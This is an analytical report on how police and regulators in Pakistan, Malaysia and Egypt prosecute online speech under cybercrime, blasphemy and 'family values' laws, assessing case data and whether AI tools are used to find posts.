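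In the 24 hours before the announcement, Punjab Police had registered nine cases and arrested ten people, eight for Facebook posts and two for material on WhatsApp. The WhatsApp cases probably began with a tip from someone in the chat or with an officer who had joined it. The legal basis of the arrests is uncertain, but since PECA reserves investigation of its offences for the NCCIA, the provincial police presumably used other laws, such as the penal code or the Anti-Terrorism Act.

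A year later, on 30 June 2026, officials told a provincial minister that the cell had got more than 3,000 accounts with sectarian content blocked in the first ten days of Muharram, according to *Bilal Yasin lauds cyber patrol teams*, a report by the state news agency APP. This figure is about eleven times the 2025 one, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 figure counts accounts flagged by a unit that had only just opened and the 2026 figure counts accounts blocked over ten full days. The officials mentioned arrests but gave no figures for them or for accounts blocked by mistake.

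Reviewing 3,000 accounts doesn't require AI either. At 300 accounts a day and ten minutes each, six or seven people working ordinary shifts could do it. Finding the accounts takes longer, but complaints, keyword searches and people the authorities already consider troublemakers would supply plenty. Because the big platforms encrypt their traffic, the PTA usually can't block a single Facebook account itself and has to ask the company to do it. The national firewall is a separate system that works on network traffic.

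The NCCIA formed its own team to monitor social media in Punjab during Muharram in 2026. APP's *NCCIA forms special team to monitor social media during Muharram* describes officers from the agency's Lahore, Gujranwala, Faisalabad and Multan regions, who were to watch suspicious accounts, pages and groups day and night for ten days. The order forbade them to leave their duty stations without permission and threatened discipline for negligence. Unlike the provincial cell, this team could open PECA cases itself instead of referring what it found.

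### From post to court

Only one of the following three prosecutions from 2026 is known to have begun with a patrol.

Hamza Ahmad Khan, a Canadian citizen doing doctoral research, disappeared in Lahore early on 19 February. A friend reported him missing and the police opened a kidnapping case. On 23 February the NCCIA brought him before a magistrate, who sent him to jail for 14 days. According to the agency's police report, quoted in The News' *Missing Canadian student found in NCCIA custody, sent to jail* (2026), officers on "routine cyber patrols" had found accounts linked to Khan that spread disinformation about state institutions on X and Instagram. The constitution requires police to produce an arrested person in court within 24 hours, excluding travel time, so the agency either arrested Khan days after he vanished or broke that rule.

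The agency charged him under sections 20, 24 and 26A, which fit the allegations poorly. Section 20 protects a "natural person", meaning a human being, while the report alleged "reputational damage to the state of Pakistan". Section 24, on cyber stalking, requires an intent to coerce, intimidate or harass somebody. Section 26A comes closest, because the report alleged that the posts seemed designed to cause unrest, but that section also requires a false statement, and the published extracts don't identify one. A trial could expose such problems, but the magistrate decided on custody well before any trial.

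The second case concerns Muhammad Bilal Ghauri, a journalist with a popular YouTube channel who had commented on X about how Major General Faisal Naseer became head of the National Counter Terrorism Authority. *Pakistan detains journalist Muhammad Bilal Ghauri over commentary on security appointment* (2026), by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), recounts that his family reported him missing from his home office in Islamabad early on 6 September. The NCCIA later confirmed that it was holding him on suspicion of spreading false information. That same day a district court gave the agency three days of "physical remand", which keeps a suspect with investigators for questioning instead of in prison. It isn't known how the agency found the post, but finding a well-known commentator's public remarks doesn't require software. The FIA had already summoned him in 2021 over alleged online defamation.

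In the third case, the complaint came from a politician, Anwaar-ul-Haq Kakar, a former caretaker prime minister whom the Islamabad journalist Shahid Maitla had accused of corruption. The NCCIA arrested Maitla on 18 November over a case reportedly filed in Quetta, in Balochistan province, according to Journalism Pakistan's *NCCIA arrests journalist Shahid Maitla in Islamabad*. A court let the agency take him there, although his lawyer said that the Islamabad High Court had already granted him bail in the dispute, according to IANS's *Global press freedom groups accuse Pakistan of misusing cybercrime laws* (2026). Journalism Pakistan reported that he later got bail. Moving a suspect across the country separates him from his lawyers and colleagues, which punishes him even if the case collapses.

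*Pakistan* (2025), a report by Reporters Without Borders, cites a government count of at least nine journalists prosecuted under PECA in roughly the first nine months after the amendment. One of them, Muhammad Aslam, had written on Facebook about corruption in a road project. His case ended when he settled out of court and took the article down. This served the person he had written about as well as a conviction would have, and much sooner. Another journalist, Muhammad Akbar Notezai, received a notice in August 2025 about an investigation he had published in 2024, before section 26A existed.

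More cases followed in 2026. The NCCIA accused Razi Tahir of posting false information on X, and he won eight days' bail, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Journalist Razi Tahir gets bail in PECA case*. Journalism Pakistan's *Journalist Razi Tahir arrested in PECA-linked case* reports that the police arrested him after a court cancelled his bail. Rehan Tariq spent six days in the agency's custody over a podcast that allegedly hurt religious feelings and stoked sectarian tension, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Rehan Tariq remanded in PECA case*. His case falls between the political prosecutions and the blasphemy cases, for which the authorities have separate units.

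Courts have sometimes reversed blocking orders. In July 2025 an Islamabad court ordered 27 YouTube channels blocked for "anti-Pakistan" content at the NCCIA's request, without notifying their owners. Several belonged to journalists in exile, whom the police could not arrest. After appeals, a court restored 11 of the channels in September. Judges can therefore correct mistakes for owners who can afford to appeal, but these 11 channels were blocked for up to two months first. Challenges to the amendment were still pending in the Supreme Court and three High Courts that autumn.

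### The government's case and the commission's assessment

Ministers have defended PECA on much the same grounds since the beginning. In 2016 the information technology minister called it part of the National Action Plan against terrorism and told parliament that Pakistan had no mechanism "to stop the misuse of cyberspace", The Express Tribune reported. The plan called for action against terrorist propaganda online and hate speech, which sections 9 and 11 address, as The News' *Cyber crimes law to help enforce National Action Plan* explained at the time. In 2026 the reasons given for stricter rules include child exploitation and obscene content, according to Dunya News' *Govt plans tougher social media rules*.

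The information minister told the human rights commission that the 2025 amendment would fight false news and protect women and minorities in particular. He said the Defamation Ordinance of 2002, which mainly offers damages and apologies, was too weak for serious offences on social media. He also said the tribunals would speed up trials, and that anyone unhappy with their decisions could still petition a High Court under Article 199 of the constitution.

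Some of this is persuasive. Women filed 58% of the roughly 20,000 cases recorded by the helpline of the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation. Azeem lists convictions that few people would object to, including that of a Karachi professor sentenced to eight years in prison for making fake profiles to harass a colleague. Pakistan does have sectarian violence, and the police have good reason to act on a post that calls for an attack on a procession. The provincial minister credited the peaceful Ashura of 2026 to the combined work of the army, police, rescue services and many others, so it is impossible to tell how much the online patrols contributed.

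But these arguments support particular sections that were in the Act before 2025. Sections 21 and 24 cover harassment and fake sexual images, section 22 covers child abuse material, section 14 covers fraud and section 11 covers sectarian incitement. None of these dangers explains why the state needs a crime of false information that covers remarks about a general's appointment, or a regulator that can remove aspersions against members of parliament.

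Azeem finds that a law meant to protect citizens is now used to control expression, and that the new agency inherits the FIA's problems without new safeguards. Women who reported harassment said officers demanded their phones and passwords without a warrant and looked through private photographs. Some women who had named their alleged harassers then faced section 20 charges. The commission wants parliament to decriminalise disinformation, strengthen judicial oversight and pass a data protection law. Its criticism carries some weight because it is an official body, not a campaign group, and because it put the objections to the minister and printed his answers.

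The assessment is imprecise on some legal details. It gives two different maximum fines for section 26A, which the Gazette sets at 2 million rupees, and it treats "aspersion" as a new crime of defamation. Under the Act, aspersion is a ground for removing a post, while harming a reputation is still a crime under section 20. The amendment did make section 20 easier to use, so Azeem's conclusion that defamation has become more dangerous is still correct, but for a different reason.

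As its critics say, the Act sends appeals from the tribunal straight to the Supreme Court, which is expensive. The minister is right that an ordinary statute can't abolish High Court petitions under Article 199. But that article lets a High Court act only if the law offers no other adequate remedy, and the government's lawyers could argue that a tribunal with a right of appeal is one.

Azeem also observes that every government has supported PECA and every opposition has resisted it. In 2022, for example, the government of Imran Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, issued an ordinance that extended section 20 to criticism of the military, the judiciary and other state institutions. The Islamabad High Court struck it down that April. In 2025, when the party was in opposition, it rejected the new amendment as an attempt to suppress dissent, Dawn reported.

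### Which tools are AI

*Pakistan* (Blavatnik School of Government, University of Oxford, 2026) is the fullest public inventory of AI in the country's criminal justice system. It is current to July 2026 and describes no tool that screens online speech. The police tools it lists work with cameras, maps and faces. Islamabad's SkyEye system follows people across camera networks, and the police attribute about 2,700 arrests to it since 2023. Punjab Emergency AI predicts where crime will cluster. Face Trace, built by the Punjab Information Technology Board, compares a face with several databases, the largest of which holds 16 million driving licence records.

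The NCCIA has an AI tool, announced in early 2026, to help investigate online child sexual exploitation, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *NCCIA launches AI tool to curb online child exploitation* (2026). Software that recognises abuse images would be little use for finding criticism of military leaders, and the announcement is not evidence that the agency uses AI to find such criticism.

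It is still reasonable to suspect that some unit uses a classifier or a language model on posts. The Information Technology Board, which built Face Trace, is a partner in Punjab's patrol cell, and the cell is connected to the Safe City camera network, whose footage AI already analyses. Zubair's cheaply trained classifier for Roman Urdu showed that the technology is easy to obtain. Face Trace could also, in principle, identify the person in an anonymous account's profile picture. An intelligence agency that helps a joint investigation team has no reason to disclose its methods.

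The evidence against automation is indirect, but I would give it more weight for the patrols that are public. Pakistani officials like to publicise their AI systems and the arrests they attribute to them, but their statements about the two Muharram patrols mention control rooms, portals, duty rosters and officers, and no software that reads posts. People could easily have produced the reported results by hand. For now, the patrols count as speech monitoring by people because automation is only inferred, though a tender, a contract or a minister's answer in parliament could change that.

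The new authority may make the question easier to answer. It can act on its own initiative against any unlawful post on any platform accessible from Pakistan, a task far too large for a small staff to do by reading posts. The amendment doesn't require it to disclose what software it buys, but section 2N requires it to give both houses of parliament and the public an annual report on its operations.

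## Online blasphemy cases in Pakistan and Malaysia

Pakistan's harshest penalties for online posts come from the blasphemy sections of its 1860 Penal Code, under which insulting the Prophet Muhammad is punishable by death. The National Commission for Human Rights (2024) counted 11 people in prison on blasphemy charges in 2020 and 767 in July 2024. It attributed most of the new cases to the FIA's cybercrime wing, which the NCCIA has since replaced. Malaysia also pursues people for posts that insult Islam, but under its communications law, which carries a maximum prison term of two years.

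### Three offences and a cybercrime charge

British colonial legislators added section 295-A to the Penal Code in 1927, and Zia-ul-Haq's military government added the other two in the 1980s.

| Section | What it punishes | Penalty | Special safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 295-A | Deliberately and maliciously outraging the religious feelings of a class of citizens | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine or both | The federal or a provincial government must approve the case |
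| 295-B | Defiling, damaging or desecrating a copy of the Quran | Life in prison | None |
| 295-C | Insulting the Prophet Muhammad | Death and a fine | An officer of at least superintendent rank must investigate |

The text of section 295-C still allows life imprisonment instead of death. But the Federal Shariat Court, which checks whether laws conform to Islam, rejected that alternative in 1990, and the death sentence has been mandatory since. The section covers indirect insults, including "innuendo", and does not mention intent. A person who forwards an image can therefore face the same charge as the person who made it.

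A cybercrime officer can act on a complaint about a post by opening a case under section 11 of PECA, the interfaith hatred offence. According to the National Commission for Human Rights, the agency uses section 28 of PECA to add section 295-A of the Penal Code, and the case may also include 295-C. The PECA charge involves officers who can obtain account data, and the Penal Code charges carry the severe sentences. Police can arrest people for most blasphemy offences without a warrant, and judges decide whether to grant bail, so an accused person may spend years in prison before a verdict. The commission found that investigators repeatedly ignored both safeguards in the table.

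Judges have done little to narrow the offence for online posts. In a ruling reported in 2018, the Lahore High Court affirmed the state's duty to act against blasphemy on social media. In a note on the case, *Muhammad Ayoub vs. Federation of Pakistan and 6 others*, Zafar objects that the court relied on a vague idea of blasphemous content and set no test for recognising it. He adds that the court cited literary works as blasphemous without considering genres such as magical realism. In response to a petition filed in 2022, the same court directed the Religious Affairs Ministry to coordinate action against such content. Pakistani courts have sometimes restrained political censorship, but in these cases they pushed officials to search harder for blasphemous posts.

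### Who looks for the posts

Since 2015, Pakistan's Ministry of Religious Affairs and Interfaith Harmony has advised the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority on objectionable content and sent it links through an online portal. The ministry's unit for this work is called the Web Evaluation Cell. A committee of clerics from different schools of Islam, academics and officials deals with sensitive material. The ministry had reported 75,865 links by 19 January 2026, according to *Web Evaluation Cell*, its page about the unit.

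According to the ministry's breakdown of the 22,012 links it has reported since September 2023, a third were pornography and about 38% fell into the three categories closest to the Penal Code offences: blasphemy, defiling the Quran and insults to holy figures. Another 1,680 links are labelled "Qadiani", a derogatory name for Ahmadis, a religious minority whom Pakistan's constitution classes as non-Muslims. The label identifies a community rather than what a post contains, although the Penal Code does forbid Ahmadis to preach their faith or call themselves Muslims. The cell has averaged about 26 links a day, which a few clerks could manage without software. The PTA had not finished processing about a quarter of the links.

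The PTA also takes reports directly from the public. An undated PTA notice, covered by the technology news site CW Pakistan, urged citizens to report offensive content and parents to watch what their children do online. The notice also announced special blasphemy cells in FIA cybercrime police stations. The human rights commission counted 15 cybercrime units with such cells and said they respond to incoming reports.

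In October 2017 the PTA's chairman, Ismail Shah, told a parliamentary committee that identifying blasphemous material without human intervention was impossible. His authority had 25 technical staff on the task and had blocked more than 13,000 links, as Raza reported in *Body to block blasphemous content on internet* (2017). Officials now sound more confident. The PTA promised "advanced technology" in its notice, and the commission uses a similar phrase to describe the FIA cells. In both cases, however, the technology is used after someone has found a post, to identify the people who shared it, including those who hide their internet address behind a VPN.

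Officials have said much less about how they find posts. The information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, told parliament in a written reply that the PTA had processed more than 1.5 million unlawful links through "proactive and complaint-based reporting", The News reported. "Proactive" could mean software, but it could equally mean staff typing search terms or working through the ministry's lists. In November 2024 the ministry wrote to the PTA that the effects of its proactive measures were not visible and that blasphemous material was still accessible, according to Dawn (2024).

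The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) used information from a petition to search for blasphemous posts, its lawyer told a court, according to State of Children's *PTA blocks 1.07m 'objectionable' web links*. It then took the matter up with the platform. The petitioner's side wanted a mechanism to block such material before it was uploaded, which would require platforms to screen posts automatically. The lawyer's reported answer described no such system.

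Automating detection would not be difficult. Programs that recognise copies of a known image have existed for years, and the crime often consists of reposting the same picture. An LLM could sort text cheaply, though it would wrongly flag many posts. The PTA may use such tools without saying so publicly. But officials have claimed only that technology helps them trace people, and the detection methods they describe do not require AI.

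### Blocked links, complaints and convictions

Pakistani officials reportedly told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that they had blocked 105,296 blasphemous URLs and won 12 convictions at trial. In a notice dated 3 July, the National Assembly of Pakistan (2025) called its Standing Committee on Parliamentary Affairs to a meeting on 8 July for briefings on what the FIA and the PTA were doing about websites that spread blasphemy. The notice contains no figures. It asked both agencies for 40 copies of a written brief, so a document with the totals probably exists, but for now the figures come only from accounts of the briefing.

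The blocking total is at least plausible, since the PTA's lawyer gave a similar one in the court case, saying the authority had processed 110,862 blasphemy links and blocked 82% of them. The rate for pornography was 99%, probably because more of the blasphemy is on social media, where the PTA depends on the platforms.

A count of links is a poor measure of how many people are involved, because a thousand accounts reposting one image make a thousand links. *Crackdown intensifies on blasphemous content* (The Express Tribune, 2026) covers a more useful source, a report that the PTA and the NCCIA submitted to parliament in April 2026. According to CW Pakistan, the authorities received 435 public complaints about content related to religious sensitivity, which led to 98 enquiries, 42 registered cases and 73 arrests. Courts convicted three people and acquitted one. Only about one complaint in ten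 became a case, and the figures cover only actions that began with a complaint.

The NCCIA has little reason to look for more work. Dawn reported that the agency's director general told a parliamentary committee it received 22,500 complaints of all kinds in 2025, or about 565 per officer, which implies about 40 officers. He said it registered 620 cases that year. The April report's figures for harassment, hate speech, false information and child sexual abuse alone add up to 1,112, so the two totals probably count different things or cover different periods.

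### The entrapment allegations

The National Commission for Human Rights began its inquiry in October 2023, after complaints that someone was luring young people into blasphemy. Its staff visited prisons in several cities and heard similar accounts in each. A woman using a false name, sometimes from a Spanish phone number, contacted a young man on Facebook or WhatsApp. She or others added him to groups that mixed pornography with blasphemous images, and asked him to share one of the images. Then she invited him to a meeting, promising a job, a visa or marriage. Men in plain clothes seized him there, often beat him, and handed him to the FIA with screenshots as evidence.

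By November 2023 the commission's staff had interviewed 301 of 331 prisoners, 93 of them in depth.

| What prisoners reported in the in-depth interviews | Number out of 93 |
|---|---|
| A woman using a false name contacted them | 83 |
| Someone asked them to share blasphemous images | 87 |
| Someone invited them to a meeting under false pretences | 87 |
| Private individuals, not officers, seized them | 31 |
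| They suffered torture in custody | 63 |
| They had to sign or thumbprint blank papers | 60 |

Prisoners who face a death sentence have a strong motive to say that someone tricked them, and these 93 may not be typical. Prisoners who share a barracks can also pick up each other's stories. Other evidence is harder to dismiss. At the Rawalpindi prison, the National Commission for Human Rights examined 30 cases and found the same complainants in different cases, even in different provinces. One case file in Karachi named eleven prisoners from different areas who had not known each other before their arrests. The intelligence branch of the Punjab police described a similar pattern in its own report, "The Blasphemy Business".

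The same people filing many complaints proves that they were organised, but not that they entrapped the accused, since volunteers who searched for blasphemy and reported it would also file many complaints. To distinguish the two, investigators need to know who sent the image first, which the phones of both sides should show. According to the commission, the FIA often accepted screenshots without a proper forensic examination, ignored the context of the conversation, and failed to pursue the women who had allegedly sent the material. In one prisoner's case, the phone in evidence was too damaged to examine.

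At a hearing in July 2024, the FIA's cybercrime representative replied that the agency follows legal procedure and uses good forensic equipment, and promised further details. Pakistan Observer's *Blasphemous content myth or reality*, an opinion piece, calls the commission's report fabricated and self-contradictory. Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. It gives both 581 and 594 as the number of prisoners in Punjab in July 2024, and its yearly table lists 213 prisoners for 2023, although the commission's staff counted 331 that autumn. These errors make the exact growth rate unreliable, but they don't affect the report's findings about repeated complainants and missing forensics.

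The human rights cell of the Pakistan Peoples Party, one of the country's largest parties, has since highlighted the allegations in a statement, according to Dawn's *PPP rights cell sounds alarms on alleged misuse of blasphemy laws*. Human Rights Watch (2025) also called for the repeal of the blasphemy law and the safe release of everyone held under it, after investigating accusations in five districts that led to evictions and forced property sales. An accusation is dangerous even without a verdict. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Pakistan* (2026) refers to dozens of mob and vigilante attacks in recent years and the government's failure to hold the attackers accountable.

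The commission wanted the government to form a joint team of investigators from several agencies, and complained after a year that the government had done nothing meaningful. In July 2025, Judge Sardar Ejaz Ishaq Khan of the Islamabad High Court ruled on a petition from families of the accused and ordered the federal government to set up an inquiry commission within 30 days. Later that month, a two-judge bench of the same court suspended his order on appeal, so the government doesn't have to set up the inquiry unless a court lifts the suspension.

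Pakistan therefore seems to have two largely separate systems. The ministry and the PTA search for posts and get them blocked, while most prosecutions start with a complainant who brings a screenshot and sometimes the suspect as well. Some complainants allegedly also supplied the blasphemous material. A more accurate classifier would not protect the accused in these cases, because it would correctly flag the image they sent as blasphemous under Pakistani law but miss the conversation that led to it. Online patrols could not have seen most of these exchanges, because they took place in private chats and groups.

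### Malaysia's communications law

Malaysia has criminal laws on religion, but its communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), relies on section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. The section makes it an offence to send obscene, false, menacing or grossly offensive content with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass, and contains no reference to religion. The maximum penalty is a fine of 500,000 ringgit, two years in prison or both. Officials call race, religion and royalty the sensitive "3R" subjects.

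On 25 July 2026 MCMC announced that complaints had led it to investigate a Facebook post that allegedly insulted Islam, and it offered the police technical help (Astro Awani, *MCMC siasat kandungan hina Islam di Facebook*, 2026). A few hours later, the newspaper Utusan Malaysia reported that the owner of a Facebook account had been arrested for insulting God and the Prophet (Khairul Mohd Ali, *Pemilik akaun Facebook hina Allah, Nabi Muhammad ditahan*, 2026). The two reports probably concern the same account.

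A case in October was more political. In his budget speech on 9 October, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim used *lighad*, an Arabic word from a verse of the Quran that means "for tomorrow". A Facebook post about the word allegedly mocked the verse. Early the next evening MCMC was still tracing the person who wrote it, according to *MCMC kesan individu disyaki hina Islam menerusi hantaran media sosial* (Amran Mulup, 2026). By ten that night it had taken a statement and seized a phone and an e-SIM for forensic examination, according to Astro Awani's *MCMC siasat individu disyaki muat naik kandungan hina Islam*. A joke about a word in a prime minister's speech can target the verse, the prime minister or both, and because the offence is broad, the regulator decides which.

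The October case could have moved that quickly without AI. A post mocking the year's main economic speech soon attracts angry readers, and MCMC referred to public unease about it. Investigators can also quickly link an account to a person if it carries a real name or phone number. MCMC mentioned no automated detection in either case. Its caseload is also small. It acted on 65 cases involving race, religion or royalty from January 2023 to May 2026, fewer than two a month, according to Berita Harian's *SKMM ambil tindakan 65 kes isu 3R di media sosial* (2026).

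Malaysia may extend these methods to Islamic offences, which are set by its states, tried in syariah courts and apply only to Muslims. Federal law caps sentences for these offences at three years in prison, a fine of 5,000 ringgit and six strokes of the cane. In July 2026 parliament heard that deviant teachings, meaning doctrines that the religious authorities reject, had moved from in-person meetings to social media and closed messaging apps, which made enforcement harder (Aslinda Nasir, *PARLIMEN*, 2026). Maisarah Sheikh Rahim's *Guna mekanisme undang-undang siber siasat kesalahan syariah* (2026) covers a proposal, made two weeks later, to use the mechanisms of cyber law to investigate syariah offences.

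Such a change could matter a great deal without creating any new crime. State religious officers would gain the help of a regulator that can trace accounts and examine phones, powers that parliament gave it with other offences in mind. A body that serves Malaysians of every faith would also help enforce rules that bind only Muslims. The change would have less effect on closed apps, which outsiders can't search.

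## Egypt: "family values" offences and the Interior Ministry's monitoring

Egyptian police regularly arrest people for dancing, swearing or joking in online videos. The usual charge is violating family values, an offence in Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law. The Interior Ministry announces many of these arrests on its Facebook page, often adding that officers noticed the video themselves. The evidence of how often cases start with monitoring is therefore better for Egypt than for Pakistan or Malaysia, but there is very little evidence on whether software does the monitoring.

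### The offences in Law 175

In 2015 the cabinet formed a committee to draft a cybercrime law. A year later, parliament's defence and national security committee put forward its own proposal and justified it by threats to the state, according to *Virtual Freedom* (Abdel Rahman, 2025), a study for the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights (EIPR), a human rights group. Much of *Law No. 175 of 2018 Concerning Information Technology Crimes* (House of Representatives of Egypt, 2018) deals with hacking, interception and bank card fraud, but the articles below matter most for speech.

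| Article | What it punishes | Prison term | Fine (Egyptian pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Violating "family principles or values in Egyptian society", or invading a person's privacy | At least 6 months | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 27 | Creating, managing or using a site or account to commit or facilitate any crime | At least 2 years | 100,000 to 300,000 |
| 34 | Any offence in the law, if the aim was to disturb public order or harm national security, the economy, national unity or social peace | Aggravated imprisonment, a sentence for serious crimes | None stated |

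Under Articles 25 and 27, a judge can impose a prison sentence, a fine or both. The law's definition of national security includes "issues related to" the presidency, the Interior Ministry and the intelligence service, so criticism of the police could in principle fall under Article 34.

The law doesn't define family values. The rest of Article 25, which is in a chapter on privacy and unlawful content, prohibits flooding someone with messages, passing personal data to advertisers without consent and publishing private images. Abdel Rahman suggests that legislators may have been thinking of abuses such as sending people unwanted sexual material. Prosecutors apply the phrase to anything they consider indecent, and even to insults. This raises the penalty for insults, because since 2006 the Penal Code has punished most of them with only a fine.

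Cybercrime cases go to the economic courts, which parliament set up for business disputes. Their judges found no guidance on family values in the drafting papers or in higher court rulings, so they rely on a single paragraph in a 2019 commentary by Bahaa al-Marri. He writes that the offence covers posts that weaken family bonds or encourage disrespect for parents or chastity, and that the trial judge decides what counts based on the values that have "settled in people's minds". This standard is hard to reconcile with a 1997 ruling of the Supreme Constitutional Court, which held that criminal laws must be clear enough not to become "nets or traps".

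The rulings contradict each other. In 2022 the Cairo Economic Court found that a man threatened family values by offering himself on Facebook as a *muhallil*, someone who marries a divorced woman and then divorces her so that she can remarry her former husband. An appeal chamber of the same court had earlier found no such threat when a TikTok user invited girls to talk privately with young men through an app.

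Prosecutors often add a charge under Article 27, which can turn a minor offence into a serious one. A person who uses an account to insult someone could face a fine for the insult and two years in prison for using the account. According to Abdel Rahman, courts have acquitted people of this charge in the vast majority of cases because they read the article as applying only to site administrators. In 2021, a court acquitted EIPR's director, Hossam Bahgat, of the charge after prosecutors accused him of insulting the National Election Authority. In a few cases, however, judges have applied Article 27 to ordinary account holders who they believed had created their accounts to commit a crime.

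### What the police may collect

Article 2 requires providers in Egypt to keep certain records for 180 days. These cover users' identities, communications traffic and devices, along with data on the content of systems under the provider's control. The telecom regulator's board can add categories. Providers may disclose the records only on a reasoned order from the judicial authorities.

The same article obliges providers to give national security agencies, on request, the "technical capabilities" they need to do their work. The Interior Ministry is one of these agencies, and a provider that refuses risks at least three months in prison and a fine of up to a million pounds. The provision sets no time limit and doesn't mention a court order. But it covers only the agencies' duties "as prescribed by law", so their power to monitor anyone has to come from another legal provision.

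Under Article 6, the investigating authority, usually the Public Prosecution, can order police to seize or trace data, search computer systems and obtain user records from a provider. Each order must give reasons and must help to establish the truth about an offence under the law. It lasts at most 30 days, can be renewed once and can be appealed before a criminal court. A prosecutor is a weaker check than an independent judge, and it is easy to argue that an order would help to establish the truth. But the article is written for cases where the authorities are already investigating an offence, and it gives them no power to search everyone's posts for one.

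Other statutes don't provide a legal basis for the monitoring either, according to the Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE), an Egyptian organisation that also represents some of the accused in court. *How does the Ministry of the Interior monitor social media users* (2026) reviews the laws on policing, telecommunications, terrorism and criminal procedure. The closest to a legal basis is the 1950 Code of Criminal Procedure, which requires police officers to look into crimes and gather evidence, and so lets them act without a complaint. AFTE considers it arbitrary to read this general duty as permission for mass surveillance.

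The ministry could still reply that anyone may read public posts. No Egyptian law expressly authorises general monitoring, but none clearly forbids officers to search these posts. The one law that might have restricted monitoring is the data protection law of 2020, which requires consent or another legal basis for processing personal data, but it exempts national security agencies and so doesn't apply to the police.

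### From the 2014 tender to the 2025 units

In 2014, four years before Law 175, the Interior Ministry invited bids for a "System for Monitoring Security Risks on Social Media Networks" that would search posts by keyword and analyse how users interacted with them. Civil society organisations challenged the tender, and AFTE announced legal action that June. The Administrative Court rejected the challenge, the news site Mada Masr reported in February 2017. The court's refusal to cancel the purchase did not in itself establish that the police have a legal power to monitor social media, and parliament did not create one when it passed Law 175 in 2018.

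It isn't clear what became of the system. AFTE writes that the project never became a formal unit but has since served as a general framework for police practice. It bases this on legal and media indications, not on a contract or a description of software in use. The tender is good evidence of what the ministry wanted in 2014 but much weaker evidence of what its officers use now.

The Public Prosecution also set up its own monitoring. In February 2018, shortly before a presidential election, the Public Prosecutor told the prosecution service to track down lies spread by "forces of evil" in the media and on social networks, and announced hotlines for the public, according to the Egyptian news site Zawia3. The service later created an electronic monitoring unit, which Abdel Rahman says watches for online crimes in real time. The unit also accepts complaints, so a case it handles may have begun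 with a member of the public.

In July 2025 the news outlet Al-Sharq reported that the Interior Ministry had set up monitoring units to combat crime on social media. Citing this report, AFTE writes that the first stage of monitoring "may rely" on AI systems that pick up keywords and patterns of expression and follow accounts even when their owners use VPNs. AFTE thinks the authorities probably use commercial tools such as Hootsuite and Sprout Social, which companies buy to track what people write about their brands, or something similar, but acknowledges that no official document confirms this. AFTE also discusses network inspection equipment, which police don't need to read public posts.

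AFTE raises the possibility of police identifying people in videos with the technology behind MOIEG-PASS, a face recognition app that the ministry introduced to verify users of its online services. AFTE describes no case in which they did so. Most of the performers whom police arrest show their faces and have large followings, so they are seldom hard to identify.

### Four hundred police statements

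AFTE's main evidence is a set of 400 statements that the ministry posted on Facebook between April 2025 and April 2026. Its researchers collected them with Apify, a web-scraping tool, and coded each by hand for the type of incident, the reason the police stepped in, the response time, the bodies involved and the outcome. The main finding concerns how the cases began. The case numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

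| How the case began | Share of statements | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of circulating content | 62.5% | 250 |
| Security investigations | 19.8% | 79 |
| Administrative campaigns and enforcement | 12.8% | 51 |
| Official reports, meaning formal complaints | 5% | 20 |

Monitoring has led to cases over dance videos and live streams that the ministry called indecent, but also over blackmail, harassment, street fights and traffic offences. AFTE describes a typical sequence in which officers notice a post, link it to a person, refer the case to investigators and make an arrest, often within a short time. Many ministry statements add that the suspect confessed to seeking views or profit, and the ministry publishes photographs of the accused or of the phones and cameras it seized.

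The figures show that the ministry presents monitoring, rather than complaints, as the normal start of a case. This matters legally because, by their own account, the police had no complaint when they began the cases that started with monitoring. A case outside the sample also fits this pattern. Police arrested Sayed Moshagheb, a member of the football supporters' group Ultras White Knights, and others after videos spread of people celebrating his release from prison. His lawyers argued that the videos had drawn the authorities' attention.

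But the ministry chose which cases to publicise, as AFTE acknowledges, and it has reasons to prefer those that make the police look alert. The 62.5% therefore can't be taken as the share of all Egyptian speech cases that begin with monitoring. The ministry has less reason to post about a theft that a shopkeeper reports at the local station, so complaints probably start far more than 5% of cases.

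The category of monitoring is also broad, because AFTE combined the ministry's various phrases about circulating content into one group. It could include clips that officers found by searching, clips they saw only after they had spread widely, and clips that angry viewers sent them. The published shares also don't separate speech offences from other crimes. A video of a street fight is evidence of an assault, and few people would object if the police acted on it. If half of the 250 cases were of that kind, the study would support a much milder conclusion about speech. AFTE hasn't published the database, so outsiders can't check the cases.

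The case count is weak evidence for or against the use of AI. Even if all 250 cases came from deliberate searches, that is about five a week, which a few officers with phones could manage. If the units do use software, it may be mainly to screen the thousands of posts that never led to a statement, and those don't appear on the ministry's page.

AFTE wants parliament to repeal Article 25, the family values offence, limit monitoring to existing investigations and make mass surveillance a crime. A ban on mass surveillance would be hard to enforce against officers who merely scroll through TikTok. Repealing Article 25 would probably do more, because officers would have less to look for.

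### The TikTok prosecutions

TikTok had between 15 and 18 million users in Egypt in 2021 and 41.3 million in 2025, according to AFTE's *From Violating Family Values to Terrorism Charges* (2026). The platform gave young people without connections or training an audience and sometimes an income. Prosecutions of its performers began in April 2020, and most of the first defendants were young women. AFTE sees the prosecutions as an attempt to control women who earned money and fame outside the family and ordinary employment.

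Haneen Hossam was a second-year archaeology student at Cairo University who posted singing and dancing videos to almost a million followers. Police arrested her on 21 April 2020, after people complained to the Public Prosecution's monitoring unit, and prosecutors charged her with violating family values. In January 2021 the Economic Court's appeal judges acquitted her in the ruling on private chats between girls and young men, because they found no clear criminal intent. But prosecutors also pursued a human trafficking charge, and in April 2022 a criminal court sentenced her to three years in prison and fined her 200,000 pounds.

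Mawada al-Adham, who posted dance videos, fared worse. Police arrested her in May 2020 for violating family values and using her accounts for criminal purposes. In June 2021 the Cairo Criminal Court sentenced her to six years in prison for human trafficking, with the same fine as Hossam. AFTE helped with her appeal. The prosecutors attached to the Court of Cassation, Egypt's highest criminal court, recommended accepting it because the evidence was insufficient, but the court upheld the sentence in February 2023. Both cases began with the family values offence, but the long sentences came from a law with much heavier penalties. Even if a court reads Article 25 strictly, defendants have little protection if prosecutors can bring another charge.

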